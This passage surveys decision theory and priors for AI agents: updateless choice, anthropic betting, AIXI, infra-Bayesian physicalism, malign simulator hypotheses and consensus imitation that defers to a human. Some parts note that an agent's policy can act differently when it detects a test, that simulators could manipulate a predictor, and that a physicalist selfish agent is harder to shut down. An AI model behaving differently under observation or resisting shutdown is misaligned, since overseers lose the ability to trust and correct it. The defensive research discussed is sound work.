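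Updateless choice often gives the same results as ordinary updating. In one of Dai's examples, an AI predicts the colour of each ball drawn from an urn that starts with five red and five white, and a logarithmic rule scores its predictions. The policy with the best average score assigns red a probability of 1/2 on the first draw and 4/9 after one red ball is drawn, which are the same probabilities Bayes' theorem gives.

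The results differ when someone's behaviour depends on what the agent would have done in another situation. In counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has seen heads can only lose by paying. But a policy of paying has an expected gain of $4,950, so an updateless agent pays. LessWrong's page on *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that agents using either of the two standard decision theories would refuse after seeing heads, although they would have agreed if asked beforehand. Such agents have a reason to rewrite themselves, which is risky.

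### The copying coin as a bet

*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) applies this approach to cases like the copying coin. The theory uses the coin's ordinary probability of 1/2, the fact that identical copies choose alike, and what the copies value, but it assigns no probability to being a particular copy.

Suppose every copy can pay £x for a coupon that is worth £1 if the coin fell tails. One copy buys it on heads, and two buy it on tails. If the agent values the total across copies, the expected gain is

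1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2

so the copies should pay up to £2/3. If the agent values the average across copies, the expected gain is

1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x) = 1/2 − x

and they should pay only up to £1/2. Someone betting for themselves alone would pay £2/3 if they gave heads a probability of 1/3, and £1/2 if they gave it 1/2. The two sides of the dispute over credence therefore bet like two agents that agree about the coin but value different things.

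| What the agent values | Highest price for the coupon | Bets as if heads had probability |
|---|---|---|
| Total across copies | £2/3 | 1/3 |
| Average across copies | £1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average across copies and ten bystanders | £11/17 | 6/17 |
| Itself only, physically defined | £2/3 | 1/3 |
| Itself only, psychologically defined | £1/2 | 1/2 |

The figure of 6/17 with ten bystanders matches the one under SSA when the reference class included them. The decision about who counts as a possible self, which looked arbitrary, becomes a decision about whose welfare to average. As the number of bystanders grows, an agent that values average welfare bets increasingly like one that values total welfare.

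Selfish agents are harder to classify. For them, Armstrong supposes that heads is equally likely to produce either of the two copies. A physically selfish copy places no value on a heads world in which only the other copy exists. It loses x with probability 1/4 and gains 1 − x with probability 1/2, so it breaks even at £2/3. A psychologically selfish copy cares about whichever copy exists on heads, because that copy has the same mind, so it breaks even at £1/2. Armstrong thinks this shows that selfishness is not a stable concept when people can be copied.

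Armstrong's argument for these prices rests on three principles. First, an agent can commit its future copies to a policy it would want them to follow. Second, how the copies came to exist makes no difference if the choices and results are the same. Third, two situations call for the same decision if they offer the same linked choices with the same payoffs. The third principle, which only the selfish cases need, is the most controversial, because one copy's decision doesn't cause the other's. Armstrong replies that every selfish agent would want all the others to follow it.

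The same analysis explains the presumptuous philosopher's bets without requiring her to believe that the larger universe is more likely. Suppose the larger universe contains a trillion times as many copies of her. If she values everyone's winnings, she should accept odds of a trillion to one when betting on the larger universe, because a trillion times as many copies of her would win there. If she cares only about herself, in the psychological sense, she should bet at even odds.

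The doomsday argument also becomes a claim about an agent's preferences. Suppose an agent values average wealth and gives humanity a 90% chance of reaching 200 trillion people and a 10% chance of stopping at 200 billion. It can have a coupon that pays £1 if humanity survives to reach the larger population, or one that pays £1 on an unrelated event with the same 90% probability. The second coupon is worth about 100 times as much to this agent, because it can also pay out in the smaller population, where a pound raises the average 1,000 times as much. The agent still gives early extinction a probability of only 10%, even though its choice looks like a fear of extinction.

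All these calculations assume that the copies choose alike, which they may stop doing once they have different experiences. Armstrong's theory lets agents assume any link between their decisions that would come true if they all assumed it. Identical copies can therefore assume that they will choose alike, but not that they will choose differently, because they would still choose alike if they believed that. When agents differ, several links may be available, each favouring different agents. The agents then need a way to divide the gains, which the theory doesn't provide.

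### What moving the dispute to values achieves

Dai writes in *Torture vs dust vs the presumptuous philosopher* that updateless choice "converts anthropic reasoning problems into ethical problems". In his example, an experiment to decide between the philosopher's two theories costs $1. If people skip it and wrongly assume the larger universe, a power plant will explode and kill someone. An agent that values total welfare must weigh one death in the smaller universe against a trillion people each saving a dollar in the larger one. If it judges that the savings outweigh the death, it should skip the experiment.

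In the comments, one reader said he would pay the dollar because he cared only about whichever world was real. Another complained that the theory solves nothing and passes the problem to an unspecified "preference". That is a fair criticism of the philosophy, since the theory doesn't determine what an agent should value. It matters less to a designer, because an agent needs values anyway. If the designer also has to choose a self-location rule, that rule can conflict with the values, which is how the agents in the copying coin and hospital cases came to count copies twice.

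Choosing a policy avoids that mistake. In the hospital case, the agents would compare total losses under each policy, counting each hospital's switch once no matter how many copies share it.

### When credences lead to the best policy

An agent that forms self-locating credences may still choose the policy it would have wanted in advance. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) investigates when this happens for causal decision theory (CDT), which compares actions only by what they cause.

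The argument for choosing a policy starts with Newcomb's problem. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a clear one containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Causal decision theory (CDT) normally recommends taking both, since the choice can't change what the closed box contains. But before the prediction is made, an agent would want to be the kind that takes only the closed box.

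Now suppose the predictor works by simulating the agent, so the agent can't tell whether it is the real one or the simulation. Taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million if the agent is the simulation, but costs $1,000 if it is the real one. If the agent assigns each possibility a probability of 1/2, taking one box has an expected advantage of $499,500, and CDT recommends it.

The choice of credence rule matters when the predictor runs a simulation only some of the time. Suppose it tosses a coin, simulates the agent on tails, and fills the box at random on heads. There is then one instance of the agent on heads and two on tails, as with the copying coin. Cooper and colleagues use generalised thirding, another name for SIA, which makes the credence in each situation proportional to the expected number of instances in it. Here, each of the three situations gets a credence of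 1/3.

If the closed box can contain only $2,500, taking one box is still worth $250 more in advance. Under thirding, CDT calculates an advantage of about $167. Thirding divides the advance gain by the average number of instances, 1.5, so the result is smaller but always has the same sign. If the agent instead gives heads 1/2 and each tails situation 1/4, taking one box appears to lose $125, so CDT makes the wrong choice.

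Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997 that when every instance of an agent is an exact copy, an agent using CDT with thirding will always accept the best policy to choose in advance. Cooper and colleagues extend this result to agents that only resemble or predict the one choosing, as long as their behaviour varies smoothly with the chooser's policy.

But the agent may also accept a bad policy. Under CDT, an agent accepts a policy if, expecting to follow it, it sees no gain from acting differently just once. This tests only whether expected value has zero slope for small changes in the policy, which can be true at a minimum as well as at a maximum.

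Cooper and colleagues give an example with twins accused of a robbery. Dorothea decides whether to cooperate with her sister Theodora, and loses 2 units if she does. Theodora faces the decision twice, with her memory erased in between, and Dorothea gains 3 units if Theodora cooperates both times. Theodora's choices depend on Dorothea's policy as though, each time, she ran three simulations of her sister and followed the majority with probability 5/6. Thirding therefore gives Dorothea a credence of 6/7 that she is one of the six simulations.

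| Policy that CDT with thirding accepts | Dorothea's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Never cooperate | 2.08 |
| Cooperate with probability 0.36 | 1.68 |
| Cooperate with probability 0.88 | 2.19 |

The third policy is the best available and the second is the worst. An agent that expected to follow the second would find both actions equally good, so it would have no reason to change. A designer who wanted the best policy would have to search for it directly or give the agent another rule for choosing among the policies it accepts.

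There are also problems in which CDT rejects the best advance policy under every credence rule that meets two modest conditions: the rule gives exact copies some credence, and it gives none to situations that can't occur. Such problems exist if another party's behaviour can jump at some point as the agent's policy changes.

Not everyone agrees that the best advance policy is the rational one. *On Functional Decision Theory* criticises a close relative of updateless choice, using a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. An agent that sees $1 million in one box gets $1,000 more by taking both, and the post argues that this is the rational choice even though agents disposed to make it usually leave with only $1,000. This is a serious objection to a theory of what an agent should do once it sees the boxes, but a weaker objection to a rule for designing agents, because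 the designer chooses in advance.

### Betting for long-term growth

The coupon calculations add up gains and losses in pounds. *Sleeping Kelly* (Abramowitz, 2025) considers a gambler who wants her wealth to grow over many rounds of the Sleeping Beauty problem. In each round, researchers wake her once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of each waking. At each waking she can bet a fraction b of her wealth on tails at even odds.

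She would maximise her expected wealth by betting everything each time, but the first heads would then leave her with nothing. Over one round of heads and one of tails, her wealth is multiplied by

(1 − b)(1 + b)²

which is greatest when b = 1/3. Her wealth then grows by about 9% per round on average. She gets the same answer on waking if she gives heads a probability of 1/3 and maximises the growth from that single bet. Her advance plan and her choice on waking therefore agree.

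Abramowitz also proves that such a gambler can't fall victim to a Dutch book, a set of bets that she would accept one at a time but that together guarantee a loss. A gambler who assigns heads a probability of 1/2 on waking can be caught this way. Suppose that before going to sleep she is offered a bet that doubles her wealth on tails and costs her 34.3% of it on heads. At each waking, she is offered another that gains 50% on heads and loses 32.3% on tails. Each bet looks favourable to her, but if she takes them all, she loses about 1.5% of her wealth on heads and 8.4% on tails.

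The gambler with a credence of 1/2 accepts bad bets because she evaluates each waking bet alone. If she accounted for making the same bet twice on tails, she would reject it. The result also depends on the bets sharing one purse. If two copies had separate purses and the agent wanted the average copy's wealth to grow as fast as possible, the best stake at even odds would be zero. The growth argument therefore supports a credence of 1/3 for a gambler who evaluates each bet alone and has one purse, but it doesn't settle what copies with separate purses should believe.

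### Boltzmann brains and simulations

An agent that chooses a policy can largely ignore Boltzmann brains without showing that it isn't one. Armstrong points out in *Boltzmann brain decision theory* that a brain that makes one decision and immediately vanishes has no effect on anything. If an agent wants to cure a disease or maintain a power grid, its choice matters only in cases where it has a lasting body and a real world around it.

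Suppose an agent thinks it is 99.9% likely to be a Boltzmann brain and can either back up its files, which would be worth 10 units tomorrow if it is not a brain, or do nothing. Backing up is worth 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 units, and doing nothing is worth zero. A higher probability of being a brain lowers the value of backing up but never makes doing nothing the better option. The agent acts as though its memories were accurate, because its actions achieve something only if those memories are roughly accurate. It can also take seriously the possibility that its log was falsified, because an agent with a falsified log can still do real damage. Carroll's ban on self-undermining theories might prevent it from considering that possibility.

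Armstrong's main exception is an agent that values happiness in the moment. A brain that survives for a few seconds can enjoy them if its choices affect its later experience. For an agent that values everyone's happiness, the value of an action a becomes

U(a) + H(a) + sum of P(b) × H_b(a)

Here U is the action's value for the agent's ordinary goals, and H is its value for the agent's own happiness. The sum covers the Boltzmann brains b that would take the same action, P(b) is the probability that each exists, and H_b is that brain's happiness. With enough brains, the sum can outweigh everything else, even if the agent is almost sure it is an ordinary observer.

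This doesn't mean that the agent should always be cheerful, because its good mood would only change which brains happened to match it, without making any existing brain happier. The sum includes only brains whose decision depends on the same reasoning, so Armstrong thinks the sum matters only while the agent is considering the problem. Another exception is the extremely rare fluctuation that produces a long-lived simulation with stable laws, in which choices can have lasting effects.

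Ordinary simulations resemble this second exception, so the agent can't ignore them. The simulation in Newcomb's problem lasts only as long as one decision, but that decision puts a million dollars in a box. For the oracle advising on war or surrender, comparing policies gives the real decision as much weight as the earlier calculation did, without a credence of 0.999, but leaves the oracle just as open to manipulation.

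A designer could prevent this by making the agent place no value on anything that happens inside a simulation. Dai thought it reasonable for an agent to value emulated and real worlds differently, and suggested that his oracle could ignore any conscious thoughts that arose in its own calculations. But an agent that placed no value on simulated events would also be indifferent to harming simulated people.

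An agent that chooses one policy can still behave differently in tests than in real use. A policy assigns actions to inputs, so it can prescribe one action when a clue reveals a test and another when there is no clue. It guarantees the same behaviour only in situations the agent can't tell apart.

### The measure problem inside the utility function

With infinitely many copies, "value the total" no longer gives an answer. If copying stations throughout an infinite universe offer the coupon, infinitely many copies gain from buying it and infinitely many lose. Armstrong says his theory still works if the agent has bounded utility or finitely many options. A bound keeps the expected values finite, but if utility depends on the total and infinitely many other people's gains have already pushed utility to its limit, every choice is equally good. Having finitely many options doesn't help if the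 agent can't rank them.

The agent could instead give each copy a weight of caring, as some supporters of UDASSA do, with the weights adding up to a finite number. With the earlier code for room numbers, which gave room 1 a weight of 1/2 and room 2 a weight of 1/8, buying the coupon has an expected gain of

1/2 × (−x × 1/2) + 1/2 × (1 − x) × (1/2 + 1/8)

The agent will pay at most £5/9, so it bets as if heads had a probability of 4/9. UDASSA gave the same figure when the weights were probabilities. Calling the weights degrees of caring changes neither the bet nor the arbitrary preference for room 1.

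A cosmological cutoff could supply the weights too, and its biases would then become preferences.

Moving the weights into the utility function also makes mistakes harder to correct. An agent that treats measures as hypotheses can drop one that predicts badly, but an agent with the weights in its utility function can't learn from any observation that it cares about the wrong copies. A designer who chose bad weights would have to notice the mistake and change them from outside.

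Dai has been undecided. In *Torture vs dust vs the presumptuous philosopher*, he says he has argued both that an individual's value should depend on the length of their description and that the choice of a prior may be more or less arbitrary.

### Predictions still need weights

When Dai first made his proposal, Jacques Mallah, a physicist on the mailing list, objected that finding something out is different from deciding what to do. Dai replied that if reasoning doesn't affect actions, nothing constrains it, and one might as well believe anything.

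But operators often want facts or estimates from an agent, such as the temperature of the cosmic background radiation or the chance that a part will fail. As in the urn example, a designer can turn prediction into a choice by rewarding the agent for accurate forecasts. If the agent has copies, the designer must also decide whose accuracy counts.

Bostrom's example of two theories that predict background temperatures of 2.7 and 3.1 kelvin shows the effect of this decision. Suppose the theories start at even odds, each universe contains a million observers, and 0.1% of instruments give the other theory's value. Then 999,000 observers read 2.7 in the 2.7 universe, and 1,000 do in the 3.1 universe. Everyone who reads 2.7 can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the first theory is true. The table shows the highest price they should pay, both in this case and when the 3.1 universe is 999 times larger.

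| What the policy maximises | Equal populations | 3.1 universe 999 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Total over all observers | £0.999 | £0.50 |
| Average over everyone who takes a reading | £0.999 | £0.999 |
| Average over those who read 2.7 | £0.50 | £0.50 |

An agent that averages only over its exact duplicates learns nothing from the measurement in either case. An agent that values the total learns from it when the populations are equal, but a large enough rival universe can cancel the evidence. An agent that averages over everyone who takes a reading learns from it in both cases. In an infinite universe, however, that average again requires a measure.

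A designer could therefore score an agent's forecasts by the average over everyone who makes the measurement, even if the agent's other goals depend on totals. The agent would still need a prior over worlds, since updateless choice removes only the need for a probability of being a particular copy. If that prior gave too much weight to worlds designed to mislead the agent, it would choose the policy that works best in those worlds.

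## Priors for agents that are part of the world they model

The universal prior is open to manipulation largely because it takes so many bits to locate one camera in a whole universe under the true hypothesis. An agent that started out knowing it was a program running in a physical world might avoid that penalty. Some researchers have tried to build this knowledge into a prior. Others expect bad hypotheses to remain and look for ways to limit the harm.

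### AIXI's view from outside

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is the standard mathematical model of an ideal agent. At each step it takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. Each of its hypotheses is an environment ν, a rule that takes the agent's actions as input and gives probabilities for its percepts. AIXI mixes these hypotheses much as Solomonoff induction does, with more weight on simpler ones:

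ξ(percepts given actions) = sum of 2^−K(ν) × ν(percepts given actions)

It then plans ahead and takes the action with the highest expected total reward under ξ.

Actions enter this formula only as inputs. No hypothesis assigns them a probability, and none describes a world in which something could damage or rewrite the program that chooses them. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating them.

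*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) describes some odd results of this outside view. Suppose someone is about to throw a towel over the agent's camera. AIXI's hypotheses are about pixels, so "physics is normal until every pixel goes black, and then everything changes" is only slightly longer than "physics is always normal". AIXI would therefore be quite unsure what happens under the towel. In physical terms, the exception would need a very long description, because the laws of physics don't single out cameras. AIXI also takes its own existence for granted, so it can't favour a theory for explaining how agents like it came to exist.

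### Predicting one's own actions

The most direct fix is to make the agent predict its actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter study joint AIXI, which applies one universal distribution to the whole alternating sequence of actions and percepts. It predicts the result of an action by conditioning on having taken that action.

The agent's own action then becomes evidence about which hypothesis is true. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight, and the agent takes action A 90% of the time under the first and 10% of the time under the second. When joint AIXI considers taking A, it raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 90% before seeing any result, whereas AIXI would leave it at 50%. This makes joint AIXI a kind of evidential decision theorist, which judges an action by the outcome it would expect if it learned it had taken that action.

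Joint AIXI can fail to learn even the simplest environment, in which each percept just repeats the action before it. AIXI gives this environment some positive weight, so the probability it assigns to the entire correct sequence of percepts never falls below a fixed level. But Wyeth and Hutter show that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's probability for the correct percepts falls towards zero. No program can generate such a sequence. They consider the worst case because joint AIXI's own choices are harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so it is difficult to guarantee anything about those choices. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence.

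This failure goes away if we rescale the universal prior's probabilities for the next symbol so that they add up to one. Joint AIXI then eventually learns any computable deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to random environments, but the question is open.

Neither result seems to affect the malign hypotheses. Joint AIXI's hypotheses still describe a single stream of data, which a program has to locate in some world. Simulators who run a copy of the agent would reproduce both its actions and its percepts, so they would keep any advantage they had.

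### Knowing that similar agents exist

Joint AIXI also has no hypothesis in its prior that describes a world containing joint AIXI, because the agent is harder to compute than anything it considers. Adding the agent to its hypotheses doesn't help, because this changes its predictions and so makes it a different agent from the one added. One solution uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same device. It avoids contradictions by answering some questions at random. Wyeth and Hutter favour this approach partly because a computer can approximate one such oracle with guesses that improve over time.

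*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, from a team mostly at Google, builds on this idea. In its framework, an agent holds beliefs about "universes", each of which generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. The framework guarantees that the agent gives positive weight to the actual universe, which includes the agent itself. The agent's predictions of itself and its surroundings then converge to the truth.

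Beliefs about oneself and about the world are no longer independent in this framework. The degree of similarity between an agent's policy and its environment is

S = log₂ [w(universe) ÷ (w(policy) × w(environment))]

where w is prior weight. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe a policy. Two unrelated agents of that complexity take about 2,000 bits, but two copies of one agent take only slightly more than 1,000, because the program can reuse the first description. A universe with two copies therefore starts with nearly 2^1,000 times the weight it would have if the agent treated the two policies as unrelated. The framework's authors prove that every universal prior links policies and environments in this way, and that there is no upper limit on S.

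These links help an agent predict others, because it can expect a similar agent in a new situation to do what it would do itself. They also change its choices in games like the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Defecting always earns 1 point more if the players' choices are unrelated, but cooperating earns 1 point more if the other player is an exact copy, because both will do the same thing. An agent that treats its choice as evidence should therefore cooperate if it is more than 50% confident that it faces a copy. An agent that considers only what its action causes would defect even if it were certain that it faced a copy.

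The same reasoning can trap an agent in a policy. The agent may believe that departing from the policy is strong evidence that it lives in a universe with very low rewards. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that such beliefs can make any deterministic policy look optimal. The agent then never departs from the policy, so it never learns that its belief is wrong. The hypothesis that simulators punish disobedience could have this effect.

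The framework does not remove the weight on unintended observers. Each universe is still a history seen from one agent's position, and short descriptions of copies would make worlds full of simulated copies easy to specify, as well as worlds with real ones. The framework was meant to explain how agents that predict one another can all be right, which is a different problem.

Part of the theory applies to agents built on large language models, which also predict sequences of actions and observations. Many agents built from the same model are also similar to each other. But developers train these models by gradually adjusting parameters on batches of examples, and researchers don't know whether this approximates Bayesian updating from a simplicity prior. The Google team expects that any practical approximation would probably give no weight to the actual universe, in which case the guarantee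 would not hold.

### Asking which programs the world runs

Infra-Bayesian physicalism removes the agent's position from the hypothesis. Each hypothesis is a joint belief about physical states and what programs output, including the agent's own. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform is then used to determine from this belief which programs the physical world is running.

The simplest case has one program, which outputs either 0 or 1. Suppose a lamp would be lit with probability 90% if the output were 0 and 20% if it were 1. The world depends on the output, so it is at least partly running the program. The two probabilities differ by 70 percentage points, so under the bridge transform the probability that the world is not running the program is at most 30%. If the lamp were equally likely to be lit for either output, this limit would be 100%.

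This test requires the agent to have a kind of uncertainty about the outputs of programs that a single probability can't express. If the agent used ordinary probabilities, the test would imply, roughly, that the world runs every program. Kosoy and Appel therefore use infra-Bayesianism, in which an agent holds a set of probability distributions and judges each policy by the worst case in the set.

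An agent of this kind locates itself by asking which worlds run its source code, so it needs no extra bits to specify a camera. In the earlier invented example of the malign prior, the honest program and the simulators' program differed in length only because of their pointers. Without the pointers, each takes 600 bits, and the odds, which had favoured the simulators by 1,024 to 1, become even.

This matches what Kosoy and Appel claim for the theory. They think simulators could still attack a physicalist agent, but that the malign hypotheses would no longer be overwhelmingly more likely than the true one. The agent could then defend itself by acting only where its main hypotheses agree. This is the only prior considered here that is designed to correct the weight given to malign hypotheses, although even odds between them and the true hypothesis would still be dangerous without a further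 safeguard.

The theory also handles large numbers of copies unusually. If a world runs the agent's program on every possible history, the agent's policy makes almost no difference to what happens there, so that world has little influence on its choices. Under SIA, a crowded universe can dominate the agent's decisions, and this would prevent that. But Bostrom's Big Worlds are universes of roughly this kind, and we may live in one, so an agent that ignored them could be ignoring the real world.

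### What physicalism costs

The theory restricts what an agent can value. Under its monotonicity principle, running more programs can never make a world worse. Suppose a selfish agent can have only two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green room. Whatever it thinks of the colours, it must rank a world with neither experience as the worst and a world with both as the best.

For a selfish agent, death is therefore always the worst outcome, and extra copies are never bad. In the version that Kosoy and Appel develop, only the best-off copy counts, so a million suffering copies don't matter if one is doing well. Humans, however, can easily imagine fates worse than death. Kosoy and Appel admit that their conclusion is odd and that it makes it harder to get a selfish agent to shut down. They suggest that people may not be perfect physicalists, or that something may be wrong with the theory.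 A note later added to the post says there seem to be ways to avoid the principle.

The 2021 theory is also incomplete. It covers only finite sets of programs and physical states, and it has no natural equivalent of the universal prior and no proof that its agents learn quickly. The comparison of 600 bits with 600 is therefore only an illustration of what a finished version might achieve. The theory also doesn't predict how a trained neural network would behave, since it assumes an agent that can refer to its own source code and reason about which worlds run that code.

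### Attempts to make induction benign

The forum post *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers more informal repairs. In its example, a person will think about a question in a sealed room for a year, and a machine predicts what they will say. The machine's operators will act on the prediction.

The first repair is to tell the machine that it is a predictor receiving data from someone, so that simulators lose the advantage of knowing this. But aliens could then build many predictors, feed them the same opening data and follow it with a manipulative message. If they build 999 for every one that humans build, 99.9% of the predictors with this evidence will see the aliens' message. A predictor that weights hypotheses by counting observers would therefore still expect that message, even though short programs no longer favor it.

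Excluding simulated people from the count doesn't solve this. The aliens could use real planets as "zoos", with real people living on them, and send tiny machines to influence what the person in the room says.

The machine could instead weight each predictor by how much of the universe its users' decision will affect. This resembles the weighting by stakes that protected the oracle advising on war. A real Earth might settle many galaxies, while a zoo would affect little. But the designer would have to specify what matters before the machine had learned anything about the universe. If the designer overvalued some useless region of space, the aliens could give their zoos access to it.

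One commenter replies that an agent with the right values would apply this weighting automatically. But if the agent has to learn those values by watching a human teacher, the aliens can distort its predictions about the teacher. The commenter then proposes a two-stage plan.

One defense against malicious hypotheses is to make the true hypothesis roughly as likely as they are. The designer could let hypotheses refer to the agent's source code using almost no bits, so that "find the place where this code is running" becomes a short description of where the agent is. Another is for the agent to act cautiously wherever the leading hypotheses disagree. Malicious hypotheses can't disagree with the true one all the time, because they lose weight whenever they do so and someone observes the answer.

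The post also claims that the original problem affects convolutional neural networks, which apply the same parameters at many points in an image, if the networks are large enough to simulate something like the Game of Life. Christiano suggested that networks that never reuse parameters are probably benign, because every step of a hidden civilisation's history would need its own correctly set parameters. His argument doesn't apply to today's language models, which use the same parameters for every word they process.

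### Asking a human when the leading models disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) makes the second stage precise. Its agent imitates a human demonstrator using a list of models of that human, whose weights it updates with Bayes' theorem. It selects every model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and those ranked above it. The agent's probability of taking each action is the lowest that any selected model assigns to it. With the remaining probability, the agent asks the human to choose.

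| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Ask the human | – | – | 30% |

Suppose a malign model has 1,024 times the weight of the honest one. It predicts that the human will press a button that gives simulators control, and the honest model predicts the opposite. An ordinary imitator would almost certainly press the button. This agent gives both actions a probability of zero, so it asks the human, who doesn't press the button. The malign model's weight then drops to zero. This works as long as α is below about 1/1,025, so that the agent still considers the honest model.

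As long as the true model stays on the shortlist, the agent never chooses an action by itself with a higher probability than the human would. The human may also choose that action when the agent asks, so at any one step the action is at most twice as likely as it would be if the human were in control. These factors of two could multiply over many steps, so safety also depends on the agent's questions to the human becoming rare.

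Cohen and colleagues prove that they do. If the true model starts with weight w, it stays on the shortlist forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. For example, if w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, the probability is at least 99.9%. The other main result limits the agent's questions. If θ is the probability of asking at each step, then

expected sum of θ³ ≤ (number of actions) × α^−3 × (24/w + 12)

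The total is finite, so questions become less frequent over time. The theory also limits how likely the agent is to cause an event that the human would almost never cause, provided the world responds to an action the same way no matter who chose it.

In a small test, an imitator with about half a million possible models sent restaurant preferences for three fussy clients, who would quit if they noticed the wrong pattern. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average, or about 4% of the expected number, and no client quit.

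The guarantees are far weaker than this performance. If the models start with equal weights, the formula guarantees only that the sum of θ³ in this example stays below about 2 × 10^50. Over the 32,768 steps of the test, the limit on bad events is informative only if the human's probability of causing the event is below about exp(−6 × 10^19).

The method also requires the true model of the human to be on the list, which Cohen and colleagues consider unrealistic in many settings. The designer must set α below that model's starting weight without knowing that weight. If α is too high, a malign model with a large enough advantage can push the true one off the shortlist, and the agent may then stop asking.

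Consensus therefore limits the damage from bad weights but doesn't correct them, and it benefits from a better prior. If α stays at a fixed fraction of w, each extra bit in the true model's description multiplies the limit on the number of questions by about 16. A prior that saved 300 bits would reduce that limit by a factor of 2^1,200.

The method works best when a human can answer the question. It could stop an agent from pressing a button that no human would press. It would help less with forecasts that the operators couldn't make themselves.

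Designers can apply a similar rule to neural networks by training several and calling a human when they disagree. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Menda and others in which an imitator of this general kind was more robust. But the proof requires at least one correct model, and networks trained on the same data by the same method may all make the same mistake. The system would then act on that mistake without calling a human.
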